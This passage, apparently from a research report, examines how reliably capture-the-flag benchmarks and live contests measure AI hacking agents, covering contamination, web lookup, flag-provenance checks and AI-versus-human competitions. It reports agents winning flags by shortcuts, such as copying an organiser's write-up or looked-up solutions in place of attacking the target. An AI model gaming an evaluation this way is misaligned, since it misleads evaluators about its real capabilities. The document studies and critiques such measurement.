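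*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) removed the difference in difficulty between test sets by using 120 machine-learning contests on the site Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set in two, normally at random. Entrants see their score on the public part throughout the contest, and the private part decides the final ranking. Even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions, the two scores stayed close, and any overfitting among the top entries typically lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the exceptions had small test sets, including one with 90 public examples, or a split that wasn't random.

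Other accounts of Kaggle are less reassuring. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) says entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which the team leading the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and finished eighth. These accounts can fit with the meta-analysis, because when the leading scores are very close, a small loss of accuracy can drop a team several places.

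This offers only limited reassurance about CTF benchmarks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse. Cybench has 40 tasks and NYU CTF Bench has 200, so both are closer in size to the exceptions than to ImageNet. The image studies also concern only the repeated use of scores. They don't address models trained on the answers, which is a separate risk for any public set of old challenges.

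### How long a challenge stays new

Once a challenge is released, it loses its protection against lookup first. Two of the write-ups the agent opened in Lee and colleagues' experiment have web addresses dated 16 September 2019 and 12 September 2022, each the Monday after that year's CSAW qualifying weekend. Organisers also publish solutions. In a run that Milner and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server for a Cybench task, so it took the flag from the organisers' write-up in their public code repository.

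Contamination comes later, when a developer trains a model on data that includes the write-ups. Lee and colleagues give the training cutoffs of their three models as April 2024, June 2024 and early 2025. The challenges in NYU CTF Bench are all older than these cutoffs, so any of them could have been in the training data. A challenge that is new to one model may also be in its successor's training data. This makes a live result hard to follow up, because a developer who runs next year's model on this year's contest is testing it on challenges that are already public.

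Challenges on standing platforms lose their protection against overfitting less predictably. Even where a site restricts write-ups, as Hack The Box and pwn.college do, anyone who has solved a challenge can share the method privately, and outsiders have no good way to check whether such solutions have reached a model's training data. A platform can stop an agent from copying another user's flag by giving each user a different one, but the agent can still copy the method.

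Researchers have tried to keep programming benchmarks from ageing by continually adding tasks. LiveCodeBench, introduced in 2024, collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records their release dates. Testers can then score a model only on problems published after its training data ends, and rerun them under the same conditions as needed. This combines much of the novelty of a live contest with the control of a fixed benchmark.

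Filtering problems by release date also has drawbacks. Two models with different training cutoffs must be tested either on different problems or on the smaller set that is new to both, and small sets give noisy scores. An agent with web access could also still look up last month's solutions. A CTF version would take more work, and write-ups would already be public by the time someone had rebuilt and checked the challenges, so it would probably need a filtered or closed network.

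### Practising the genre

Even new challenges use the same kinds of weak cipher and memory bug that appeared in earlier contests, so a team can tune its agent on years of old challenges before entering. Milner and colleagues cite CTF-Dojo, a project that packaged 658 public challenges and trained agents on 486 successful runs, with gains of up to 11.6 percentage points. They object that CTF-Dojo accepted any run that produced the flag without checking how the agent got it, so the training may have rewarded shortcuts as well as attacks.

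Practising on old challenges is not cheating, since human players do it too. The resulting improvement reflects offensive ability only to the extent that it would carry over to targets that nobody designed as a puzzle.

target_practice, the challenge from the first section, contains some of each. Finding its unsafe jump took the kind of decompiling that analysts do on real software. But the description told players that "This pwnie can JUMP!", the program had a function named cat_flag, and the player knew from the start that there was a flaw to find. Someone attacking ordinary software gets none of this help. An agent trained to look for function names containing "flag" would do better on many new challenges without being any better at attacking a company's servers.

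This gain would be better described as overfitting to the genre than as overfitting in the usual sense, because it would carry over to new puzzles of the same kind but not to other security work. Live competitions don't protect against it, because their challenges follow the same conventions as the old ones.

The nearest parallel is ARC-AGI, whose designers keep the scoring tasks private and give every task a different underlying rule. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that models can still overfit if the private tasks are too similar to public ones that are well represented in the training data. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, and in its reasoning the model translated the numbers into ARC's colour scheme. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but Chollet and colleagues say they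 can't measure how much that knowledge helped. CTF conventions and write-ups are also widely available online, so current models have probably learned the CTF format too.

Web search raises a similar question about what counts as skill. Lee and colleagues treat searching as a normal part of solving a challenge, since human players usually begin by looking up the type of flaw and known techniques. Their web-enabled agent started target_practice with a general search for common challenge types, found a tutorial site called CTF101 and applied what it read to the program. A model can also use search to learn techniques published after its training data ended, as a real attacker might.

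The boundary between research and looking up the answer isn't always clear. An agent can fairly use a page that explains an attack on a type of cipher, but not a write-up of the challenge itself. A write-up of a nearly identical challenge from last year falls between the two, and a tester can judge this case only by reading the log to see how much the agent still had to work out.

Testers can check more directly for overfitting to CTF-style puzzles by running an agent, before and after CTF training, on tasks that need the same techniques but have no hints, no flag format and no promise that a flaw exists. If training raises the agent's CTF scores but doesn't improve its results on these tasks, it has mainly become better at puzzles.

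## Experiments that run the same agents on old and new challenges

If old challenges inflate scores, an agent should do worse on new challenges of the same difficulty. In 2025, Lee and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST tested this by running six agents on NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges come from past CSAW contests, and in five live contests. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but it is much harder to tell how much of it comes from contamination.

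### Six agents, one team account

Lee and colleagues built software called CTFusion so that several agents could share one team account without seeing one another's solves. It places a proxy (an intermediary program) between the agents and the contest website.

An agent requests the challenge descriptions and files through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside tools. It works on the challenge in its own container and sends any flag it finds to the proxy. The proxy forwards the first correct flag for each challenge to the contest website. It presumably forwards earlier wrong guesses too, because it has no correct flag to compare them with. Once it has a correct flag, the proxy checks the other agents' flags itself and returns each result only to the agent that submitted the flag. It also keeps a separate record for each agent, so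 a challenge that one agent has solved still appears unsolved to the other five.

Human teams therefore saw one extra team, and each challenge gained at most one extra solve. This limit matters in contests where a challenge becomes worth fewer points each time a team solves it.

CTFusion can connect to any contest hosted on CTFd once it has the address and login details. The researchers picked five online events listed on CTFtime for January to August 2025. They chose events that ran on CTFd, allowed programs to access them and covered a range of categories.

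| Contest | Dates in 2025 | Challenges | CTFtime weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CubeCTF | 4–7 July | 16 | 24.71 |
| UIUCTF | 26–28 July | 31 | 69.35 |
| WWCTF | 26–28 July | 55 | 24.48 |
| SekaiCTF | 16–18 August | 37 | 55.00 |
| ScriptCTF | 16–18 August | 37 (inferred) | 24.68 |

The six agents combined three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two harnesses. One harness, EnIGMA, keeps tools such as debuggers open between commands. The other, D-CIPHER, divides the work between a planner and executors that each carry out one subtask. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, and an attempt ended if it reached a spending limit of about $3 or the agent gave up.

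The old set had 180 challenges. The researchers started with 210 and removed four they had used while developing CTFusion and all 26 they had flagged as faulty or odd, apparently including those they had repaired.

### Results by model and harness

Lee and colleagues report percentages, from which one can work out the number of solves:

| Model | Harness | New challenges solved (of 176) | Old challenges solved (of 180) |
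|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 17 (9.7%) | 35 (19.4%) |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 9 (5.1%) | 26 (14.4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 12 (6.8%) | 31 (17.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 10 (5.7%) | 23 (12.8%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 9 (5.1%) | 22 (12.2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 9 (5.1%) | 19 (10.6%) |
| All six agents | | 66 of 1,056 (6.3%) | 156 of 1,080 (14.4%) |

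The total of 176 challenges is also an inference. All six live percentages fit it exactly, and the four contests with published counts have 139 challenges, which leaves 37 for ScriptCTF. The paper's figures for GPT-4.1 differ slightly, since the text gives a live average of 7.10%, or 25 solves, while the table implies 26. Only 26 is consistent with the averages reported for the two harnesses.

Every agent did at least twice as well on the old challenges. The overall gap is 8.2 percentage points. Treating all the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.6 to 10.7 points, which is too narrow because six agents attempted each challenge and an easy one is easy for all of them. In the worst case, all six would always succeed or fail together, so the results would carry only as much information as one run per challenge. The interval would then be roughly 2 to 14 points, which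 still excludes zero. Both intervals allow for luck in which challenges turned up but not for the choice of contests, and five contests are a small sample of the hundreds held each year.

### Were the new challenges harder?

Lee and colleagues say that difficulty and contamination are both likely causes of the gap, but that they can't separate them. They control for difficulty using the CTFtime weight, which averages 31.6 for the CSAW rounds in the old set and 39.6 for the live contests. They therefore describe the two as broadly comparable, with the live contests somewhat harder on average.

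The live set has a higher average weight because of UIUCTF and SekaiCTF. The other three contests, which supply 108 challenges and make up most of the live set, have weights just under 25, close to the median for the CSAW rounds. The agents' placings imply at least seven solves in UIUCTF and SekaiCTF together, which leaves at most 59 solves in 648 tries (9%) for the other three. So the agents did worse than on the old set even in contests with similar weights.

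Contests with similar weights may still differ in difficulty. The three contests' weights are between 24.48 and 24.71, just under CTFtime's cap of 25 for first-time events, so they may reflect the cap rather than voters' opinions of the contests.

A different mix of categories could also explain a little of the gap, but not much. On the old set, the agents solved 27% of miscellaneous challenges, 18% in both reversing and web, 11% in binary exploitation, 10% in cryptography and 5% in forensics. For the mix alone to lower the average to 6.3%, nearly three quarters of the live challenges would have had to be forensics, even if all the rest were cryptography.

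The budget may have made the scores very sensitive to difficulty. Of the failed attempts on the old set, 45% ended because the agent reached the $3 limit. In another 30% the run froze, for example because a script never finished, and in 24% the agent gave up. With so many attempts reaching the limit, an agent could solve far fewer challenges if they took only slightly longer.

The live runs also had a deadline. UIUCTF and WWCTF overlapped, so six agents making three attempts at each challenge could need up to 1,548 attempts in 60 hours, and the researchers ran everything on one server with a six-core processor. If the load caused more runs to freeze, part of the gap is unrelated to the challenges. This explanation is a guess, because the paper's breakdown of failures covers only the old set.

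The drop was similar for all three models, whose scores on the old set were 2.2 to 2.4 times their live scores. The new challenges may have been harder, as the new images were in Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test sets. Contamination could also produce this pattern if all three developers trained on the same public write-ups.

A better control would match old and new challenges by the share of human teams that solved them or by how long the first team took to solve them, both of which contest scoreboards record. The match would still be imperfect because contests attract different teams. At UIUCTF, 65% of registered teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 35% at CubeCTF.

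### How firm is the ranking of the models?

GPT-4.1 came first, Gemini second and Claude third on both the old and the new challenges. Lee and colleagues conclude that, at least in their experiment, old benchmarks inflate scores but don't change the ranking of the models. If this held generally, a cheap public benchmark could still show which model is better.

The live results are too thin to support it. Adding up the two harnesses, each model had 352 tries:

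| Model | Live solves | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 7.4% | 5.1% to 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 6.3% | 4.2% to 9.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 5.1% | 3.3% to 7.9% |

The first- and last-placed models differ by eight solves, or 2.3 points, with an interval from about −1.3 to 5.8, so their true order could easily be the reverse. These calculations again treat the runs as independent. Comparing the models challenge by challenge might be more precise, but it would need the individual results. Three models would also fall into the same order on both sets one time in six by chance.

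GPT-4.1 led only when it used the EnIGMA harness, with which it solved 17 challenges. With D-CIPHER it solved nine, the same as Claude and one fewer than Gemini. The agents' ranking also changed between contests. In CubeCTF, Claude with D-CIPHER would have placed 90th of the 375 teams that solved anything, well ahead of the other five agents. In UIUCTF, Claude with EnIGMA would have come last of 642. In SekaiCTF, only GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA earned a place.

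A tester would need about 1,800 independent tries per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.3 points. With two harnesses, that would take around 25 contests of the same average size.

### What web search added

Comparing old and new challenges can't show how an agent got its flags. Lee and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out, using only the old challenges.

In the first experiment, they gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its solves across the three models rose from 68 of 540 (12.59%) to 130 (24.07%). The logs contained the 71 cases of answer lookup described earlier, most of them copied flags. Lookup could account for the whole gain, since there were only 62 extra solves. It may account for less, because the agent might have solved some of those challenges without lookup, and several cases might concern the same challenge.

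The instructions also pushed the agent towards looking up solutions. They required every plan to begin with a web search, and the example plan had the agent research "techniques and solutions" for the type of challenge. Human players start with a search too, but they can't find the solution that way in a live contest, while an agent working on a 2018 challenge often can. The experiment is good evidence that NYU CTF Bench is unsafe to use with open web access, but little evidence of how often an agent would look up answers without being told to search.

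Search also can't explain the gap between 14.4% and 6.3%, because the agents in that comparison had no search tool. Running the search-enabled agent in the live contests would have shown whether legitimate research improved its results, since there were no write-ups to find.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to suppress memorised answers by adding an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt. It began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and told the model to rely on its own reasoning. They ran the experiment with GPT-4.1 and Gemini because the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they had used was no longer available.

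| Model | Solved with the normal prompt (of 180) | Solved with the added instruction (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 18 |
| Both | 49 of 360 (13.6%) | 35 of 360 (9.7%) |

D-CIPHER's score fell by 3.9 percentage points, or 29% of its original value. Lee and colleagues infer that a significant part of its success on the old set probably comes from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

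Taken at face value, the result would explain about half of the gap. The live score was 5.4% with the same harness and the same two models, so the gap was 8.2 points. The instruction removed 3.9 of those points.

There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. A model can't forget what it knows on request, but being told to can make it more hesitant. Read literally, an instruction to avoid pre-trained knowledge also rules out everything the model has learned about ciphers and memory bugs. The researchers meant to allow normal security knowledge, but the wording doesn't make that clear. They also meant the instruction to stop the agent from searching online for earlier solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of recall and lookup.

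The drop may also be partly chance. Treating the two sets of runs as separate samples gives a confidence interval for the difference of about −1 to 9 points. Both sets used the same challenges, so a paired test could give a clearer answer, but its result would depend on how many challenges went from solved to unsolved and how many went the other way. A net loss of 14 challenges would be very unlikely to be chance if 14 were lost and none gained, but it could well be noise if 40 were lost and 26 gained.

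The experiment lacks a control that adds the same instruction in a live contest, where the model has no solutions to remember. If the number of solves fell by a similar share there, the instruction would be suppressing legitimate knowledge.

The survey by He and colleagues conflates these experiments. The 71 cases are lookups by the agent with web search, and the 29% drop comes from the experiment with the changed prompt, which removed no cases. The survey calls the 71 cases "memorization events" and says that removing them lowered the success rate by 29%. One of its figure captions also reports the 29% relative drop as 29 percentage points, which is impossible because no agent in the main comparison scored above 20%.

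### Checking how each flag was won

A tester can also keep the old challenges and examine each log to see whether the agent earned the flag. Milner and colleagues automated this with a tool, CTF-Abacus. It turns a log into an ordered list of steps, each containing an action and the response to it. A language model then labels each step with a phase of an attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a flaw, and a specific technique.

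The tool next looks for the first step that actually exploits the target and the first place where the flag appears. It can read the flag's first appearance from the log, but identifying the exploit takes judgement, and the tool has no reference solution to compare with. The classification depends mostly on which of the two comes first. When a flag appears only in the model's own reasoning, a human reviewer decides where it came from.

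Milner and colleagues applied this to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, a Hack The Box set and a 50-task benchmark called CTFTiny. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran in the default version of D-CIPHER with a limit of $3 per attempt. The agents produced a flag in 1,056 (76%) of the 1,388 attempts left after the researchers excluded 47 as unusable.

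| How the flag first appeared | Classification | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| In output from the target, after an exploit | Genuine solve | 770 |
| In output from the target, with no exploit before it | Exposed flag | 151 |
| In an outside source | Looked up | 8 |
| In the model's reasoning, worked out from the challenge | Derived | 115 |
| In the model's reasoning, from memory | Recalled | 9 |
| In the model's reasoning, from a leak, a guess or an unclear source | Other | 3 |

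The model earned 73% of the flags under the strictest reading, which requires a visible attack. Derived flags also deserve credit because the model worked out the answer without running anything, and including them raises the share to 84%. The remaining 16% is enough to matter to anyone using these benchmarks, but most of it comes from badly protected flags.

The share of flags without support varied by benchmark, from 9% on CTFTiny to 31% on Cybench. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40% had a mixture of visible attacks and other routes to the flag. Counting only visible attacks lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the usual scores and the strict ones was 0.60 overall, where 1 means the same order. On individual benchmarks it ranged from −0.06 to 0.88, although these figures are very noisy with only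 six models.

Two models from different developers labeled every run, and security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the labels. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" labels and 86.7% of the "exposed flag" labels, so the labels are fairly reliable for totals but not for deciding a single disputed flag.

Simpler checks did much worse. Milner and colleagues searched for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. The search marked 28% of the flags won by an attack and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. The same command can be legitimate or a shortcut, depending on what came before. For example, listing the readable text in a program was a legitimate part of solving target_practice, but would print the flag in a badly built challenge.

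Lookups were far rarer here than in the web search experiment, at 8 of 1,056 flags. The two experiments used different models and challenges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the instruction to start with a search caused many of the 71 lookups in the web search experiment.

Applying the same classification to live runs would help. On new challenges, agents should almost never win flags by recalling or looking up answers, but they should still find exposed flags. Milner and colleagues tested only existing benchmarks. Lee and colleagues searched their logs for lookups but did not classify how agents won every flag.

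### No known repeat with current models

No known study has repeated the comparison between old and new challenges with the frontier models of 2026. The three models that Lee and colleagues used are several generations old, so the 6.3% is almost no evidence of what agents can do in a contest now. The gap may also have changed. It could be wider because newer models have been trained on more write-ups, or narrower if they are strong enough to solve most challenges in either set.

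The nearest related test used only new challenges. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran three Claude models in four harnesses on 17 unreleased challenges written for a university contest. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, with a budget that rose from $3 to $10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Harness | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 | Solved with Opus 4.1 | Solved with Haiku 3.5 |
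|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With Sonnet 4.5, the four harnesses averaged 49%. This isn't comparable with the 6.3%, because the challenges and budgets were different, but it shows that agents don't always score low on new challenges. Scores also varied fourfold between harnesses running the same model on the same challenges. Tang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to restricted tools, such as a network tool that couldn't hold an interactive session. EnIGMA and D-CIPHER are specialised CTF harnesses, so the gap between old and new challenges might differ in size for a general coding agent such as Claude Code.

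*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compares benchmark results with reports from live contests, but calls its case studies observational. It finds that agents struggle with the same kinds of challenge in both settings, including new mathematical cryptography and race conditions (flaws that depend on the exact timing of events). This agreement suggests that benchmarks are a partial guide to which challenges are hard. The paper also infers from solve rates on medium-difficulty benchmark challenges that an agent would finish in the upper half of a live leaderboard. That inference is less certain, since every agent Lee and colleagues tested did at most half as well live as on the old set.

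Testers could repeat the experiment without fitting every run into a contest weekend if they saved challenges newer than the model's training data, as LiveCodeBench does for programming. With write-ups blocked, they could run the model as often as they need for reliable error bars, as long as the developer keeps that version available.

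## Competitions that pit AI teams against human teams

Running an agent on saved challenges measures how many it solves, but not how it compares with people given the same time. For a direct comparison, organisers have let AI and human teams work simultaneously on the same new challenges. The first large comparison of this kind came in March 2025, when Palisade Research, the AI safety group where Petrov and Volkov work, ran tracks for AI teams in two contests on Hack The Box. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes an earlier tournament in which machines competed only against one another. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held it in 2016, with seven computers and no human operators.

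### AI vs. Humans: twenty challenges to solve offline

The first event, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges, all in cryptography or reverse engineering. To make it easy for AI teams to enter, Petrov and Volkov used only challenges that a player can solve on one computer after downloading the files. They used React&Plan, an agent from the earlier work by Turtayev and colleagues, to set the difficulty, aiming for it to solve about half of the challenges.

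| Agent | Challenges solved (of 20) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code agent | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 |

The challenges were easier than planned. React&Plan solved 70% of them, and four of the seven agents missed only one. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) gives slightly different counts: eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges.

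The ranks depend heavily on that one missing challenge. According to Hack The Box, 19 human teams solved all 20, so CAI, an agent built by a security start-up, came 20th as the fastest team with 19 solves. If any one of the four agents had found the last flag, it would have finished in the top 20. The top teams solved all or nearly all of the challenges, so the contest can't show how far the best agents are from the best people.

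Hack The Box guesses that the agents may have failed on the last challenge because the solution required reading a program's memory while it ran, or because the program's code was heavily disguised. The first guess relies on the claim that coding agents read code without running it, which is wrong for any agent with a terminal, including Claude Code.

Saturation also hides the effect of the harness. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on theirs. The person who built imperturbable spent 17 hours, mostly on prompts that stopped the model from guessing flags, made it inspect the files before choosing a strategy and recommended suitable tools. Palisade gave an off-the-shelf Claude Code a prompt for solving CTFs. All three agents solved 19 challenges. The extra work on CAI may have been wasted, or the challenges may have been too easy to show its benefit.

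The AI teams were about as fast as the best human teams. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by CAI's developers, reports that CAI ranked sixth overall in the first three hours, after which they paused it. Anthropic also says that Claude is as fast as elite teams on the challenges it can solve. Petrov and Volkov had expected the agents to be faster than people and asked the human teams how they had kept up. The players attributed their speed to long experience with the standard techniques that such challenges need.

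### Cyber Apocalypse: most targets on remote machines

A week later, four agents from two AI teams entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger annual contest with 62 challenges. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with a remote machine.

| Agent | Challenges solved (of 62) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code agent | 5 | 2,496 |
| Palisade's Aider agent | 3 | 2,953 |
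| Palisade's React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 |

Palisade's Claude Code agent, which tied with CAI in the first event, solved a quarter as many challenges as CAI in this one. Petrov and Volkov explain that their harness was not designed to work with remote machines, which left the agent unable to solve about 40 of the 62 challenges. This probably does not fully explain the gap, because the agent solved only 5 of the roughly 20 remaining challenges. Those were presumably harder than the ones in AI vs. Humans.

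The Palisade agents' ranks therefore reflect a missing connection as well as hacking ability, so they don't show that Claude Code was a far weaker hacker than CAI. The missing connection also means that the result usually quoted for this event comes from a single agent.

### Registered teams and active teams

Petrov and Volkov report that AI teams reached the top 5% in AI vs. Humans and the top 10% in Cyber Apocalypse. Both percentages are out of all registered teams, but only 158 of the 403 teams in the first event and 3,994 of the 8,129 in the second solved anything.

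| Agent and event | Rank | Position among registered teams | Position among active teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20 | 20 / 403 = top 5% | 20 / 158 = top 13% |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859 | 859 / 8,129 = top 11% | 859 / 3,994 = top 22% |
| React&Plan, Cyber Apocalypse | 3,199 | 3,199 / 8,129 = top 39% | 3,199 / 3,994 = top 80% |

React&Plan solved two of 62 challenges and finished ahead of about 60% of the registered teams, mostly because so many of them solved none. Among active teams, it finished ahead of only about 20%.

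The most useful base for the ranking would be the number of teams that attempted a challenge. A team that registered and never opened one provides no evidence about human ability. Teams that tried for days and failed do provide evidence, but the count of active teams leaves them out. Hack The Box published the number of teams that made an attempt in NeuroGrid, a contest it held in November 2025, where 1,337 human teams registered, 958 attempted a challenge and 441 solved one. If the same share of registered teams made an attempt in Cyber Apocalypse, CAI finished in roughly the top 15%, but this is only a rough guess because the two contests may have attracted different people.

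A team's percentile rank depends on who entered, whichever group of teams it is calculated against. Both of Palisade's events were open to the public, and their players ranged from casual participants to professionals. Placing in the top 13% of such a field is a much weaker result than placing in the top 13% of a final that teams had to qualify for.

### A time horizon from platform timestamps

Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon, following a method that the research organisation METR had developed for software tasks. The method records how long people need for each task and whether the AI succeeds, then fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

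P(AI solves the task) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task and b is a measure of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The first event was too close to saturation for such an estimate.

The human times came from Hack The Box, which reports the median across participants. It starts timing when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or starts its server, and stops when the participant submits the flag. With these times, Petrov and Volkov found a horizon of about one hour. When they repeated the estimate using only the top teams, with different cut-offs for "top", the results stayed within the same order of magnitude.

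The clock measures elapsed time, though, and teams in a contest often have several challenges open. Suppose that a player working alone opens three challenges at 10:00 and then spends an hour on each:

| Challenge | Time spent working on it | Actual work | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00–11:00 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| B | 11:00–12:00 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| C | 12:00–13:00 | 1 hour | 3 hours |

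The platform records six hours for three hours of work, and sleep could add much more in Cyber Apocalypse, which ran over six calendar days. The curve depends only on the ratio of the time t to the horizon h, so if the recorded times were all twice the real ones, the real horizon would be half as long, or about 30 minutes.

Other errors make the recorded times too short. If five teammates spend an hour on one challenge together, the recorded time is one hour, although they did five hours of work. Teams that never find the flag have no solve time, so the median for a hard challenge comes from the few strong teams that succeeded, and a typical team would have needed longer.

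These errors differ from one challenge to the next, so no single correction would fix them. The one-hour estimate is useful as an order of magnitude for the agents of March 2025. It isn't comparable with AISI's time horizons, which use a stricter success rate and a different measure of human time.

### NeuroGrid: 120 AI teams and 958 human teams

NeuroGrid was larger on the AI side than either of Palisade's events. It ran for 72 hours and had 36 challenges in nine areas and at four levels of difficulty. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for heads of corporate security, gives these figures:

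| | AI teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one challenge | 87 | 441 |
| Most challenges solved by one team | 32 | 36 |

The AI teams' agents connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, and people could oversee them. The results therefore describe people working with agents, and the amount of human help varied. *Neurogrid CTF* describes 0ca's entry, which came fifth among the AI teams. 0ca mostly started runs and encouraged the agents to try something new when they gave up. For five challenges, 0ca worked more interactively with a model in the code editor Cursor, then stopped because it was expensive.

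The best human team beat the best AI team by four challenges. Hack The Box takes this as evidence that human experts still have an edge on the hardest problems. Group size weakens that interpretation, because the best of 958 human teams will usually beat the best of 120 AI teams even if both groups are equally good. According to 0ca, the top human team also solved all three of the challenges that no AI team solved. But if only one human team in 200 could solve a given challenge, there would be a 55% chance that none of 120 equally good AI teams could.

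Money also limited some AI teams. 0ca began with a free model and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex only on the last day, when it solved two hard and two medium challenges that were still open. 0ca concluded that running several strong agents in parallel from the start would have been better. The models of the time could therefore probably have beaten the top AI score with a larger budget.

### Why "3.2 times" and "70% higher" describe the same contest

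The same briefing reports that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times higher and also that it was 70% higher, or 1.7 times as high. Both figures can be correct because they cover different teams and average the results differently.

The 70% compares the average share of challenges solved, 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, among teams that solved at least one. The 3.2 covers every team that made an attempt, including those that solved nothing. This favours the AI teams, since 46% of the human teams got at least one flag, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams. Counting the unsuccessful teams as zeros changes the averages to

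AI: 27% × 87 / 120 = 19.6%

H: 16% × 441 / 958 = 7.4%

The AI teams' average is then about 2.7 times the human one. The step from 2.7 to 3.2 comes from the averaging. Hack The Box calculated the ratio of AI to human solve rates separately for each challenge and then took the mean of the 36 ratios. Two invented challenges show what this does:

| | Human teams | AI teams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
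| Easy challenge | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Hard challenge | 2% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Average | 21% | 35% | |

The ratio of the two average solve rates is 35 / 21, or about 1.7. The average of the two ratios is (1.5 + 5.0) / 2, or 3.25. In general, with AI solve rates a and human solve rates h, the ratio of averages is itself a weighted average of the separate ratios:

Σa / Σh = Σ [(h / Σh) × (a / h)]

Each challenge's weight is proportional to its human solve rate. In the example, the hard challenge has a weight of 2 / 42, or about 5%, compared with 50% in the simple average of ratios. The simple average is higher whenever the AI advantage tends to be larger on challenges that few people solve.

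The simple average also depends on which group's rate is the numerator. In the example, dividing the human rate by the AI rate gives 0.67 and 0.2, which average 0.43. The same data would then make the AI teams 2.3 times as good as the human teams.

Hack The Box says it chose the average of ratios so that challenges with many participants wouldn't dominate the result. But challenges with very few solves can dominate it instead, because a handful of extra flags can double their ratios. The 2.7 figure is a better measure of how many more challenges an AI team solved than a human team.

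### Top teams, difficulty and speed

The AI advantage in NeuroGrid was smaller among stronger teams, falling from 3.2 among all teams to 2.84 in the top quarter of each group, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top twentieth. Hack The Box concludes that AI helps weaker players more than it helps experts.

That may be true, but the ratio would probably have fallen anyway. More than half of the human teams that made an attempt solved nothing, and restricting the comparison to the top quarter removes them all. Groups scoring near the maximum of 36 also have little room to outscore each other. The last figure is uncertain because the top twentieth of 120 AI teams is only six teams.

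The ratio rose from 2.40 on very easy challenges to 3.89 on medium ones, then fell to 2.97 on hard ones. Two of the three challenges that no AI team solved were hard, and each counts as a zero in the average for hard challenges. The ratios by area ranged from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding, where players repair vulnerable code. The 36 challenges covered nine areas, so each area's ratio is based on only about four challenges and is weak evidence of what AI is generally good at.

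Reports of the AI teams' speed seem to conflict. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) says AI teams were slightly slower on average across all teams that solved a challenge, while Hack The Box's briefing says they were 43% faster. The briefing uses the median time for each challenge. A few extremely slow solves could raise a mean but would barely affect a median. In the top 5%, the briefing says AI teams finished challenges about four times as fast, but this comparison includes very few AI teams.

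### Who chose to enter

Help Net Security describes NeuroGrid as possibly the largest controlled dataset of its kind. All teams faced the same challenges, but they chose whether to work with AI. The prize for the top three AI teams was $50,000 in AI credits, which would appeal to people who had already built an agent. These people may be more skilled or more persistent than the average entrant on the human side, which may explain some of the AI teams' advantage. Some "human-only" teams may also have used AI.

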